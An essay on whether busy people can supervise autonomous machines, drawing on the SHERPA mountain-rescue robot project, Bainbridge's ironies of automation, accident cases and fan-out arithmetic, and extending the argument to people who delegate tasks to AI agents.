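# The ironies of automation in search and rescue: can a busy human supervise an autonomous agent?

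## The busy rescuer and the machines that work without supervision

Human oversight of an autonomous machine means watching one that chooses its own steps and stepping in when something goes wrong. This usually happens in a cockpit or a control room, where watching is somebody's whole job. In other settings, the person responsible for the machine has a more urgent task and checks it only occasionally. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described "ironies of automation", results of automating that are the opposite of what designers expect, such as a human operator who becomes more important but less prepared. Mountain rescue is a clear example to consider because a group of European engineers designed a team of robots for a rescuer too busy to watch them.

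*Application of Robotic Technologies to Mountain Rescue* (Melchiorri, 2013) describes how the Italian Alpine Club's rescue service searches for missing hikers in the Italian Alps. The service had more than 7,000 volunteers and carried out 6,504 operations in 2012. A search begins with a phone call and a drive to the nearest road. Tracking dogs suggest which valleys to try, and teams of four or five people then search for about four hours at a time, climbing or descending as much as 800 metres. They carry no special sensors and rely on sight and hearing. Phones do not always have a signal, the search may last several days, and a team that has searched an area still cannot be sure that the missing person is not there.

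With robots added to that search, small drones fly ahead and scan the gullies, a larger aircraft maps the valley from above, and a rover follows on the path with batteries and equipment. The drones send video to a tablet, but no one is free to look at it, because the rescuer is on a steep slope listening for a voice and the rest of the team is spread out among the trees.

### The SHERPA project

The robots in this scene come from SHERPA, a research project that ran from February 2013 to January 2017. It cost about €11.3 million, of which the European Union paid €8.55 million, according to the University of Bologna's *SHERPA* page. Bologna led the project, and the other academic partners were in Naples, Linköping, Leuven, Zurich, Bremen and Twente. Two small companies and the Italian Alpine Club also took part. The club's role was to use the robots and judge the results.

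*The SHERPA project* (Marconi, Melchiorri and colleagues, 2012) is the founding document. This short paper was presented at a rescue robotics symposium three months before the work officially started, so it is good evidence of what the designers intended but not of what the robots could later do. It gives every member of the team a nickname. The "trained wasps" are small drones with cameras or radio receivers, safe enough to launch by hand, that extend what the rescuer can see. The "patrolling hawks" are larger aircraft that fly at 50 to 100 metres, build rough three-dimensional maps and relay radio signals. The "intelligent donkey" is a ground rover with a robotic arm that carries about 20 kilograms and recharges the wasps. The rescue service was more enthusiastic about the aircraft than about the donkey, which Melchiorri listed as "useless in winter". The full team therefore suits a summer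 search for a lost walker better than an avalanche rescue.

The human in the team is called the "busy genius", and might be a mountain guide, a forest guard or a trained specialist. Lorenzo Marconi, the Bologna professor who headed the project, told Mathieu for *Dealing with danger* (2016), a Euronews report, that rescuers are geniuses because they have experience that machines cannot yet imitate. The word "busy" matters more for the design. CORDIS, the European Union's register of research projects, describes the rescuer as often busy and "thus unable to supervise the platform". The robots therefore need a high level of autonomy, according to the University of Bremen's *SHERPA* page.

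The designers chose this premise, and could instead have put a second person in charge of the drones. *Multimodal Interaction with Multiple Co-located Drones in Search and Rescue Missions* (Cacace, Finzi and Lippiello, 2016) notes that a fully dedicated operator is the typical arrangement. The designers could also have made every robot wait for the rescuer's orders, but Marconi and colleagues rejected a purely hierarchical arrangement and distributed responsibility across the team, so that each member, human or robot, takes on what it can do best. Patrick Doherty, who led the Linköping group, told Mathieu, "The systems aren't really commanded by humans." The rescuer points to a region on the map and presses a button, and the software works out the flight paths.

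There are good reasons to let the machines work without supervision. Watching a tablet distracts a rescuer from the slope, and a rescue team has few people to spare. The premise that rescuers are too busy to supervise also suits roboticists, since a project about robust autonomy depends on it. But sharing the work with machines does not settle who is responsible for it. If a drone skips a gully, the rescue service still has to explain the search to the family.

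### What a few seconds of attention can do

A rescuer who cannot supervise continuously can still contribute. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning and Execution for Multiple Drones in Search and Rescue Missions*, Bevacqua, Cacace and colleagues (2015) expected "sparse and sketchy interventions" from someone standing in the same terrain as the drones. Cacace and colleagues called such inputs incomplete but highly valuable, and built a system to receive them. The rescuer wears a headset and an armband that senses muscle activity and movement. Typically, the rescuer says "go there" while pointing. The software fills in what the rescuer leaves out, such as the route, and uses default values for any missing distance or angle.

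The same system can shift control between full autonomy, where the drones fly themselves, and teleoperation, where the rescuer flies one by hand. Between these extremes is mixed initiative, in which human and machine can each start, change or interrupt a task. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays on the idea, adds that, ideally, each side contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time.

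Cacace and colleagues turned this into a simple sum. Let a(t) be the position that the software has planned for the drone at time t, and h(t) the displacement that the rescuer has added by gesture or voice. The drone then aims for

m(t) = a(t) + h(t).

Each steering input from the rescuer adds to h. When the rescuer stops steering, h shrinks smoothly and the drone returns to its planned path. If the rescuer pushes the drone outside a permitted zone, the software plans a new path from there. The armband vibrates to signal how far the drone has strayed from its plan. A rescuer can therefore nudge a drone around a rock face and go back to climbing without taking over the flight. However, the sum does not cover how the rescuer learns that the drone needs a nudge.

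### Supervisors and what they hand over

The rescuer is a supervisor, answerable for an autonomous machine's work but not controlling it moment by moment. A busy supervisor has a different main task and can give the machine only brief, irregular attention. Sheridan, in *Automation*, broke supervision into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. A rescuer can do the first two in a moment, by pointing at a valley before setting off. Monitoring, diagnosis and intervention are harder to fit in, because they are needed when the machine has a problem, whether or not the rescuer is free.

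The supervisor gives the machine delegated autonomy, meaning permission to pursue a goal and choose the steps without asking for approval of each one. The degree of autonomy varies. A hawk that scans a marked region is free to choose its route and little else. At the far end of the range, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes software agents free to pursue any number of sub-goals without explicit checks or permissions. The paper defines delegation as more than dividing up tasks, because it also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. An order like "Scan that valley" conveys the task well enough but very little about the boundaries.

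To step in sensibly, a supervisor also needs situation awareness, which has three layers: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Suppose a wasp has slowed down over a ridge. The rescuer may see on the tablet that it is slow (perception), realise that it is fighting a headwind (understanding), and foresee that its battery will run out before it gets back to the rover (anticipation). A glance can be enough for perception, but understanding and anticipation depend on knowing what the wasp was doing earlier, when the busy rescuer was not watching.

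### Four parts of oversight

Oversight has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting in time. This division follows *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The loop has no separate step for time, but the paper lists delayed information as a cause of poor monitoring and urgency as a factor in whether an intervention is feasible.

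A hypothetical fault shows what a rescuer must do for each part. A wasp drone is scanning a wooded gully with a thermal camera, which detects body heat. The camera fails, but the drone keeps flying and the software marks the gully as searched.

The rescuer can notice the fault only if a sign of it appears while they are able to look. They will not see a small icon on a tablet inside a rucksack.

Understanding a cue takes longer than noticing it. A blank thermal picture may mean a dead camera, thick tree cover or an empty gully, and each calls for a different response. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting a cue and interpreting it as separate preconditions, because a person can notice a cue and still misunderstand it.

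The rescuer then has to decide whether to send another drone, walk to the gully or leave it for tomorrow. That takes authority and local knowledge, so SHERPA's nickname for the rescuer, the "busy genius", is well justified here.

How long rescuers have to act depends on daylight, batteries and the condition of the missing person. After an avalanche, the time is very short. According to Melchiorri, about 93% of buried people are still alive within the first 15 to 20 minutes, after which asphyxia sets in. A correct decision made after forty minutes may come too late to save the person.

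A supervisor needs all four, and strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human "in the loop" of a software process, meaning a person whose input or approval is part of it, has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. Separating the four also helps in interpreting research, because an experiment that measures how quickly people spot a fault does not show whether they would have known what to do about it.

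Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them the time and resources. SHERPA's "busy genius", the rescuer, has the training and is nominally assigned to oversight, but the system is designed for someone who lacks the time. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so creates an illusion of human control.

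### The same position at a desk

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human input. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Someone who gives an agent a long task and turns to other work is in much the rescuer's position. That person writes an instruction of a sentence or two, leaves the agent to fill in the rest, and checks on it occasionally, but is still responsible for the result. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, observed that agents can work on a problem "for hours, days", and that more autonomy means less oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and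 Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that users must oversee the agent while pursuing a goal of their own, and that agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the same change as a shift from commanding to supervising, with attention as the scarce resource.

The first limit of this comparison is physical danger. A rescuer who studies a tablet on a steep slope may fall, while an office worker who checks on an agent loses only some time. The office worker's inattention is therefore more of a choice, and an employer or a better screen could change it more easily.

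Drones' limited speed makes them easier for a busy rescuer to supervise than software agents would be. The drones that Cacace and colleagues had in mind fly at no more than 15 metres per second and stay up for 25 minutes, which limits how much can happen between two glances. Software has no comparable limit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) names superhuman speed and scale as practical obstacles to oversight, especially where agents interact with other agents and subagents.

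Oversight also depends on what a person can undo. A search team can't recover an hour spent in the wrong valley, but a programmer can often restore a deleted file from a copy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own customers, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model classified nearly a million actions to produce that figure, about half of them in software engineering. The figure is for single actions, though, and a supervisor cares about whole tasks. If irreversible actions fell at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so that many tasks contain none and some contain several. Even a reversible mistake stays in place until somebody notices it, so undoing it depends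 on the first part of oversight.

### The question and the evidence

Can a person whose main task is something else notice, understand, decide and act in time when an autonomous machine goes wrong? No single study can answer that for both mountains and offices, and the available kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish. Theory gives reasons to expect trouble and helps identify where it might occur, but not how often. Calculations can show how long a machine may run between glances, provided that someone has measured how fast its performance decays. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause such as boredom or divided attention, but usually with volunteers who have nothing at stake. Field trials test real robots on real terrain, but with few participants and with engineers standing by. Studies of skill track what happens to people over months or years of relying on a machine. Accidents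 and court cases show what people did when the consequences were real, though searches that went well are less thoroughly documented. Logs of AI agents at work cover enormous numbers of ordinary users and show when they stepped in, but seldom what they missed. Tests of remedies compare supervisors with and without some form of help, which is the comparison a rescue service or an employer would need before deciding how much to delegate.

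## Bainbridge's argument and how far it fits a busy supervisor

Much of the theory behind doubts about human oversight comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper in a control engineering journal. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as power generation, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In the plants she described, automatic controllers handled normal operation and a person took over when something abnormal happened. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be.

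### The premises

Bainbridge argues that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove the operator from the system. But they can only automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody thought of as a job or provided support for. Designers' own errors can also be a major source of operating problems.

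The operator then has to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process smoothly from one steady level to another with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how far to move a control and when deteriorates most, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now perform like a beginner. They also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections, and every further correction adds to their workload.

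Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the process behaves, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge illustrated this with the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. People also build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching does little without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

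Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists more of conclusions the operator has already drawn about what the process will do next and how to respond than of the readings themselves. The picture takes time to build, so operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time and must decide on minimal information.

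Checking is also difficult because it requires sustained attention. Citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

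Bainbridge's remaining premise is that an operator who must judge an automatic controller's decisions has an impossible task. A company installs the controller because it decides faster than a person can, using more variables and more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgment should settle a disagreement.

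Bainbridge ended her argument with what she called "perhaps the final irony", which is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of practice at handling trouble when alarms are a frequent part of their normal work, but they get none in a plant that almost never fails.

### What fades and what does not

Bainbridge described three weaknesses that develop at different speeds. Manual and cognitive skills fade gradually through lack of practice. Attention fails within a single watch. She added that people monitor a machine less effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, but she did not claim that years of monitoring make them permanently worse at it. The third weakness is present from the start, because an operator who was not controlling the process never built a picture of its current state.

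Later writers often merge the loss of skill with the loss of awareness. Mitchell and colleagues, who apply Bainbridge to AI agents, attribute to her the view that automation degrades the operator's skills and awareness together, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their claim is broader than hers and needs separate evidence for skills and for awareness. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), another paper on overseeing AI agents, follows the history more closely. It credits Bainbridge with the point that operators lose the experience they need to intervene, and later research with finding that reliable automation makes people complacent.

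The distinction matters when a rescue service chooses a remedy. Regular flying practice for volunteers would still leave nobody looking at the tablet during a search, and a loud alarm without that practice might summon someone who had forgotten how to fly.

### The rescuer in the operator's place

Bainbridge wrote about operators who have too little to do. She described their job as very boring but very responsible, and knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. A mountain rescuer has too much to do, which weakens several of the ironies. Rescuers on a steep slope are attending to other things, not staring at a quiet display for half an hour, so their attention doesn't fail in the way Mackworth measured. They also don't lose status or motivation by minding a machine, because the rescue is still their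 main job.

Rescuers' central skills are also less likely to fade than a plant operator's, because rescuers regularly practise climbing, first aid and moving casualties whether or not they use drones. The one skill at some risk is choosing where to look, if the software gradually takes over that choice.

Bainbridge worried that former manual operators would lose their skill and that later generations would start without it. For piloting and fault-finding, a mountain guide resembles the later generations, since the guide may never have been a pilot. Rescue work also provides few chances to learn these skills. If each of the Italian service's 6,504 operations in 2012 took one team of five, its 7,000 or so volunteers went out fewer than five times each on average. If drones had flown on every operation and one operation in twenty had produced a fault that needed a human, each volunteer would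 have been present at a fault about once every four years. If one person in the team handled each fault, each volunteer would handle one about once every twenty years. The fault rate is invented, and volunteers would go out more often if searches were larger, but no plausible correction would give them regular practice.

Shared control reduces the manual skill a rescuer needs, because someone who only makes small corrections to the drone's course does not need a pilot's sense of timing. It no longer helps when the software fails and the rescuer has to fly by hand.

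Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks only partly fits SHERPA. Its designers considered the human's job and gave the rescuer decisions that require local knowledge. But faults such as a dead camera or a drone caught in a tree are still left to the rescuer because the software cannot handle them, and skill in mountain rescue is little help with either.

Her premise that the human is checking a superior machine also fits only part of the supervisor's job. Rescuers use a drone because it covers ground quickly and none of them is free to do so, not because it is better than a guide at predicting where a lost walker would go. The guide can still judge at a glance whether the drone is in a sensible valley. It is much harder to judge whether the image software has missed a person among the trees, since checking would mean watching the video, which would use up the time the drone was supposed to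 save. Bainbridge mentioned a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse for a similar reason. The operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. A rescuer who doesn't trust the drone and searches the gully again on foot is in the same position.

Lacking a picture of the system's current state is clearly a bigger problem for the rescuer than for the plant operator. Plant operators could take 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, but the rescue drones in Cacace and colleagues' work can stay in the air for only 25 minutes. A rescuer who needed as long as the plant operators would use up most or all of the flight. A drone is much simpler than a power station, so a few minutes might be enough, but a rescuer on a rope may not have even that long.

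The final irony also becomes harder to avoid. In a plant, frequent alarms at least keep the operators in practice. A busy rescuer cannot deal with frequent alarms, so the drones have to be reliable, but reliable drones give the rescuer no practice. The service would have to provide that practice through training, for volunteers who already spend their free time learning rescue.

### Needed most when busiest

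Bainbridge noted that an operator who takes over from a failing machine should be more skilled than average and "less rather than more loaded". This was achievable in principle in the plants she wrote about, because the operator was idle until the alarm went off and the extra load came from the fault itself.

In the mountains, the supervisor is already busy before the automation fails, and the same conditions often cause both the workload and the failure. Wind that pushes a drone off course also makes a ridge dangerous to cross, and failing light hampers both cameras and climbers. An emergency that needs the supervisor is therefore likely to come when the supervisor is busiest, an irony that Bainbridge's idle operator did not face.

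A small calculation shows how a shared cause matters. Suppose a four-hour search includes one hour of storm. The rescuer is too occupied to look at a tablet 80% of the time in the storm and 20% of the time in calm weather, which averages 35% over the whole search. Suppose also that drones develop faults five times as often per hour in the storm. Then five out of every eight faults occur during the storm, and the chance that a given fault finds the rescuer occupied is

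(5/8 × 0.8) + (3/8 × 0.2) = 0.575,

or about 58%. These numbers are made up. The direction of the effect is not, because anything that makes faults more frequent and the rescuer busier at the same time will push the figure above the average. Someone who measured how busy rescuers are over a whole day and assumed that faults arrive at random would be too optimistic.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), looked at what experienced people do in this position. They were studying proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers stepped in only for exceptional situations. They taught the proposed rules to a pilot, a flight dispatcher and four working controllers with almost 14 years' experience on average, then gave the group an incident to resolve. An aircraft had lost its radio, and possibly its altitude reporting, where two streams of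 traffic crossed.

One controller wanted to take charge of all incoming aircraft at once, but the others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". Another idea was for every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance. One controller replied that they "couldn't care less" about such messages when busy with an imminent problem. The group considered controlling only the nearest aircraft but decided that a mixture of controlled and uncontrolled traffic might be worse. They never agreed on a plan. One of them finally asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the pilots had a better view of the problem on their own displays.

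Dekker and Woods concluded that a supervisor who steps in only for exceptions is in a double bind. Intervening early is hard to justify because there is little evidence yet that anything is wrong, but intervening late means taking over a situation that has already deteriorated. The study was exploratory, with a handful of participants around a static display, so it cannot show how often supervisors face this bind. But the participants had no hard time limit and could talk to each other, unlike a rescuer on a rock face. If the rescuer stops early to check a slow drone, the check takes time from the search and usually turns up nothing, while waiting may mean that the drone is lost and the gully is still unsearched at nightfall.

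Dekker and Woods also distinguished between an "anomaly", which is a process that departs from what people expect, and an "exception", which is a judgment that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping. A drone slowed by the wind is an anomaly. It becomes an exception if the software will fail to bring the drone home. A busy supervisor wants alerts only for exceptions, but software can detect anomalies far more easily.

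Some of the research that Bainbridge reviewed supports SHERPA's decision to rely on autonomy when the supervisor is busy. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to suggest that automation is most useful when workload is high. But she also quoted Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they had a lot. Overload may therefore sometimes make people interfere with a machine when they understand it poorly, rather than making them passive.

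Faults and busyness are probably less closely linked for someone who has given a task to an AI agent in an office, where bad weather doesn't cause both the agent's mistakes and the person's meetings. A deadline can still connect them if it leads the person to hand over more work and check less of it.

### Accidents since 1983

Barry Strauch, who had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's claims with what happened later. His 2017 review extends her title to *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* and describes several accidents that closely match her account.

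On one cruise ship, the captain and the staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised its turning limit to stop the alarms. They then handed over to the second mate, who knew nothing about these settings, and left the bridge. When the turns grew, the second mate took manual control, as operators are usually advised to do. The steering corrections caused larger and larger swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had predicted that an operator who took over might start this kind of oscillation. The case is better evidence of the danger of taking over without knowing the system's state than of skills fading from disuse, since Strauch does not show that the second mate had ever steered better.

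Another of his cases illustrates her warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. A Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with steadily larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered only just above the sea. A drone holding its position against a rising wind could similarly look normal on a rescuer's tablet until its battery ran low.

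In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton. For more than 17 hours, the operators misread them as a harmless break in the flow. They restarted the pumps twice, which forced out more oil. They called in supervisors, who made the same mistake. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who does not review the relevant knowledge will be no better at taking over. The operators and supervisors noticed the alarms and had hours to think, but they misunderstood what was happening, and more attention would not necessarily have prevented that.

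Strauch added other ironies, one of which is that repeated experience of an error does not necessarily cure it. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airline crews relying on an automatic throttle failed to notice in time that their speed was wrong, even though the industry investigates accidents thoroughly and circulates the reports. Designers also keep adding more functions than any affordable training can cover, so people qualify to operate systems they only partly understand. This problem would be worse in a volunteer rescue service than at an airline.

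Strauch doubted that anyone would resolve the ironies soon. No developer can guarantee a fault-free system, so companies, regulators and the public will insist on a human who can step in, and that human will have the weaknesses Bainbridge described. But Strauch conceded that accidents had become rarer. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge's paper appeared, and at the time of Strauch's review its last fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. A machine that rarely fails can make an activity safer overall even if people handle its remaining failures badly. Accident reports also overrepresent failed takeovers, because smooth ones seldom lead to investigations, so the reports can confirm that Bainbridge's mechanisms are real but not how often they operate.

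### Beyond plants and cockpits

Nearly all this evidence concerns trained professionals in control rooms, cockpits or ships' bridges, so it may not apply to a mountain guide or an office worker. Strauch acknowledged that many assumptions about highly automated systems come from research on complex industrial systems rather than everyday ones whose users have little training. But he pointed to simulator studies of ordinary driving, in which people reacted more slowly to a sudden hazard when the car was more automated.

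Time pressure is the other difference. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, accepts that an industrial control room may have much stricter time limits than other workplaces, and recommends checking how strict they are before applying her conclusions. It adds that people in other settings probably have to make fast decisions under stress more often than we think. This point is convincing for rescue, where fading daylight and the missing person's loss of body heat limit the time available. It is weaker for a programmer who can stop an agent and read through what it did. Bainbridge observed that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

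Bainbridge's premises about skill, memory and attention describe people in general, so they should apply wherever someone stops practising a task or watches for something rare. Her points about bored operators, professional training and arriving early for a shift are specific to control rooms. Applying her argument to a busy supervisor requires replacing those points with facts about the supervisor's workplace.

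### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is best known for her work on situation awareness. She summarised the research since Bainbridge as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the conundrum also applies to AI, and added five ironies specific to AI.

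Endsley's first irony, that AI is still not very intelligent, is out of date. Endsley wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict likely next words, and AI models have advanced far beyond that. The other four ironies concern what happens as AI gets better, so they have become more relevant. People find a more adaptive system harder to understand, especially if it keeps changing. When a system is more capable, they are worse at compensating for its faults and have more trouble seeing its limits and biases. When it communicates in natural language, they find it harder to judge how far to trust it. A better system also makes fewer mistakes for people to catch, and Endsley does not establish whether that outweighs the added difficulty of supervising it.

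Her point about compensating is especially relevant to a busy supervisor. People who realise they have lost track of a situation usually slow down and gather information. But Endsley's review of 37 studies found that people's sense of their own situation awareness matches objective measures very poorly. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. A supervisor who checks a machine only occasionally therefore can't rely much on feeling up to date when deciding when to check again.

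Her point about natural language applies more to AI agents than to drones, because a drone's blurred thermal picture at least looks unreliable. A person returning to an agent after an hour will often start with its written summary. Confident, fluent prose omits the cues people normally use to judge information, such as where it came from, how recent it is and whether any of it conflicts.

Endsley said that these problems matter much less where the risk is low, such as when software recommends a film the viewer dislikes. She was interviewed for *Five AI paradoxes*, an article in the journal of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety.

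### The worker that designers imagine

Everything so far treats the human as the weak part of the system because people forget, lose attention and are slow to catch up. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to that starting point in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has compared people with machines since the 1950s and found people unreliable. The field therefore tries to make human performance less variable through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet systems work largely because people vary what they do to fill the gaps that designers left. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to relabel channels and rearrange the display on a new patient monitor before every operation to get what they came to call the "normal" screen, which let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

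Hollnagel and Dekker argue that designers rely on a "Worker-as-Imagined", who follows the rules most of the time and becomes creative when the rules run out. Bainbridge made a similar point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She also rejected simple lists of what humans and machines each do best, so the criticism applies more to her field than to her. Hollnagel and Dekker do identify one gap in her paper, which is that she did not explicitly discuss the common assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. If drones take over scanning gullies, the rescuers' routes, radio traffic and idea of what counts as a searched area may all change.

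SHERPA's "busy genius" is an imagined worker of this kind, too occupied to supervise but brilliant whenever the robots need help. The criticism is useful because it makes the designers responsible for finding out what rescuers actually do with a drone when things go wrong. It is less useful for predicting when improvisation will succeed. The anaesthetic teams adapted a display before the operation began, so they had time to see whether the new arrangement worked. The second mate on the cruise ship improvised during an emergency, without knowing what settings the captains had chosen, and made the swings worse. A rescuer who has to help a failing drone will usually be in a situation more like the second mate's.

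## How long a robot can be left alone: the arithmetic of divided attention

The longer a drone can work alone before it starts to fail, the less often a rescuer has to help it, but that help may come too late if the rescuer is rarely free. Robotics researchers developed the arithmetic for this in the early 2000s, mainly to estimate how many robots one full-time operator could run. It can also show whether someone with another main job can run even one.

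### Neglect time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich started from the idea that a robot performs worse the longer its user ignores it. A robot's neglect time (NT) is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In their simplest example, a robot travels in a given direction and stops at the first rock or tree, so its neglect time is roughly the time it takes to reach an obstacle. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user needs to get the robot working properly again, including choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened to it, planning what to do and giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich thought most of this effort was mental, not physical.

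Each cycle of neglect and interaction lasts NT + IT, and the user is occupied for IT of it. One robot therefore takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the user's time. The number of robots that would fill all of that time is called the fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explained the "plus one" more intuitively in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot works alone, the person has time to deal with NT/IT others, and the "plus one" is the original robot.

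Suppose a drone can search for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. A dedicated operator could handle 10/1 + 1 = 11 such drones, each taking up about 9% of the operator's time.

Now suppose a rescuer is free for one minute in every 20 and spends it on a single drone. The drone works acceptably for the next 10 minutes and is then beyond its neglect time for nine, or 45% of the mission. More free time would not help if it came in one block. A rescuer free for three minutes in every 30 is free 10% of the time, which is more than the drone needs. But the drone would still go 27 minutes without attention, 17 of them beyond its neglect time.

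### What measured fan-outs look like

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Participants raced each other for prizes, each with 18 robots available, and the researchers measured the average number active. In cluttered mazes, the simplest robots had a fan-out of about 1.5, while robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles reached 5.1. With fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.1. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, they ran into obstacles sooner and their fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, which means that a person with nothing else to do could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

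An operator with a high fan-out may keep the robots productive without knowing which ones are in trouble. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, predicted that one pilot could handle 10.6 drones inspecting buildings, since each drone needed about 25 seconds of attention about every 263 seconds. Six experienced pilots then supervised simulated fleets through a headset. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the state of the drones, the pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Yet each drone inspected almost as much in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and five to ten as the practical range.

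The number of robots one person can supervise varies widely with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour, according to Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, although the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

### Time spent waiting

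The basic formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT). A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not realised that it needs help. The corrected formula is

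fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone in the earlier illustration waited four minutes for attention, the estimate would fall from 11 drones to 10/(1 + 4) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a military mission. On average, 263.7 seconds were lost because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention, compared with 35.0 seconds lost in queues. Including these waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software assisted the operator. The estimate fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

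The exact figures are uncertain because only three people used each version and the researchers inferred from inactivity that someone had missed a problem. But a rescuer on a slope would probably take longer to notice a problem than these operators, who sat in front of the screens with little to do except watch the drones and answer occasional questions.

The corrected formula gives a fan-out of two for that rescuer, who cannot keep up with one drone. The drone reaches its limit after 10 minutes and waits another nine, so the fan-out is 10/(1 + 9) + 1 = 2. The result never falls below one, however long the wait, because the formula is based on the assumption that the person can run the first robot. Cummings and Mitchell meant it as an upper limit for operators whose job is to look after the vehicles.

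Crandall and colleagues' test for a team of dissimilar robots suits a busy supervisor better. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. If the climb counts as another robot that needs 19 minutes of attention at a stretch, a drone with a neglect time of 10 minutes fails the test. It would pass if it could work alone for 19 minutes, or if the rescuer could stop for a minute after every 10 minutes of climbing.

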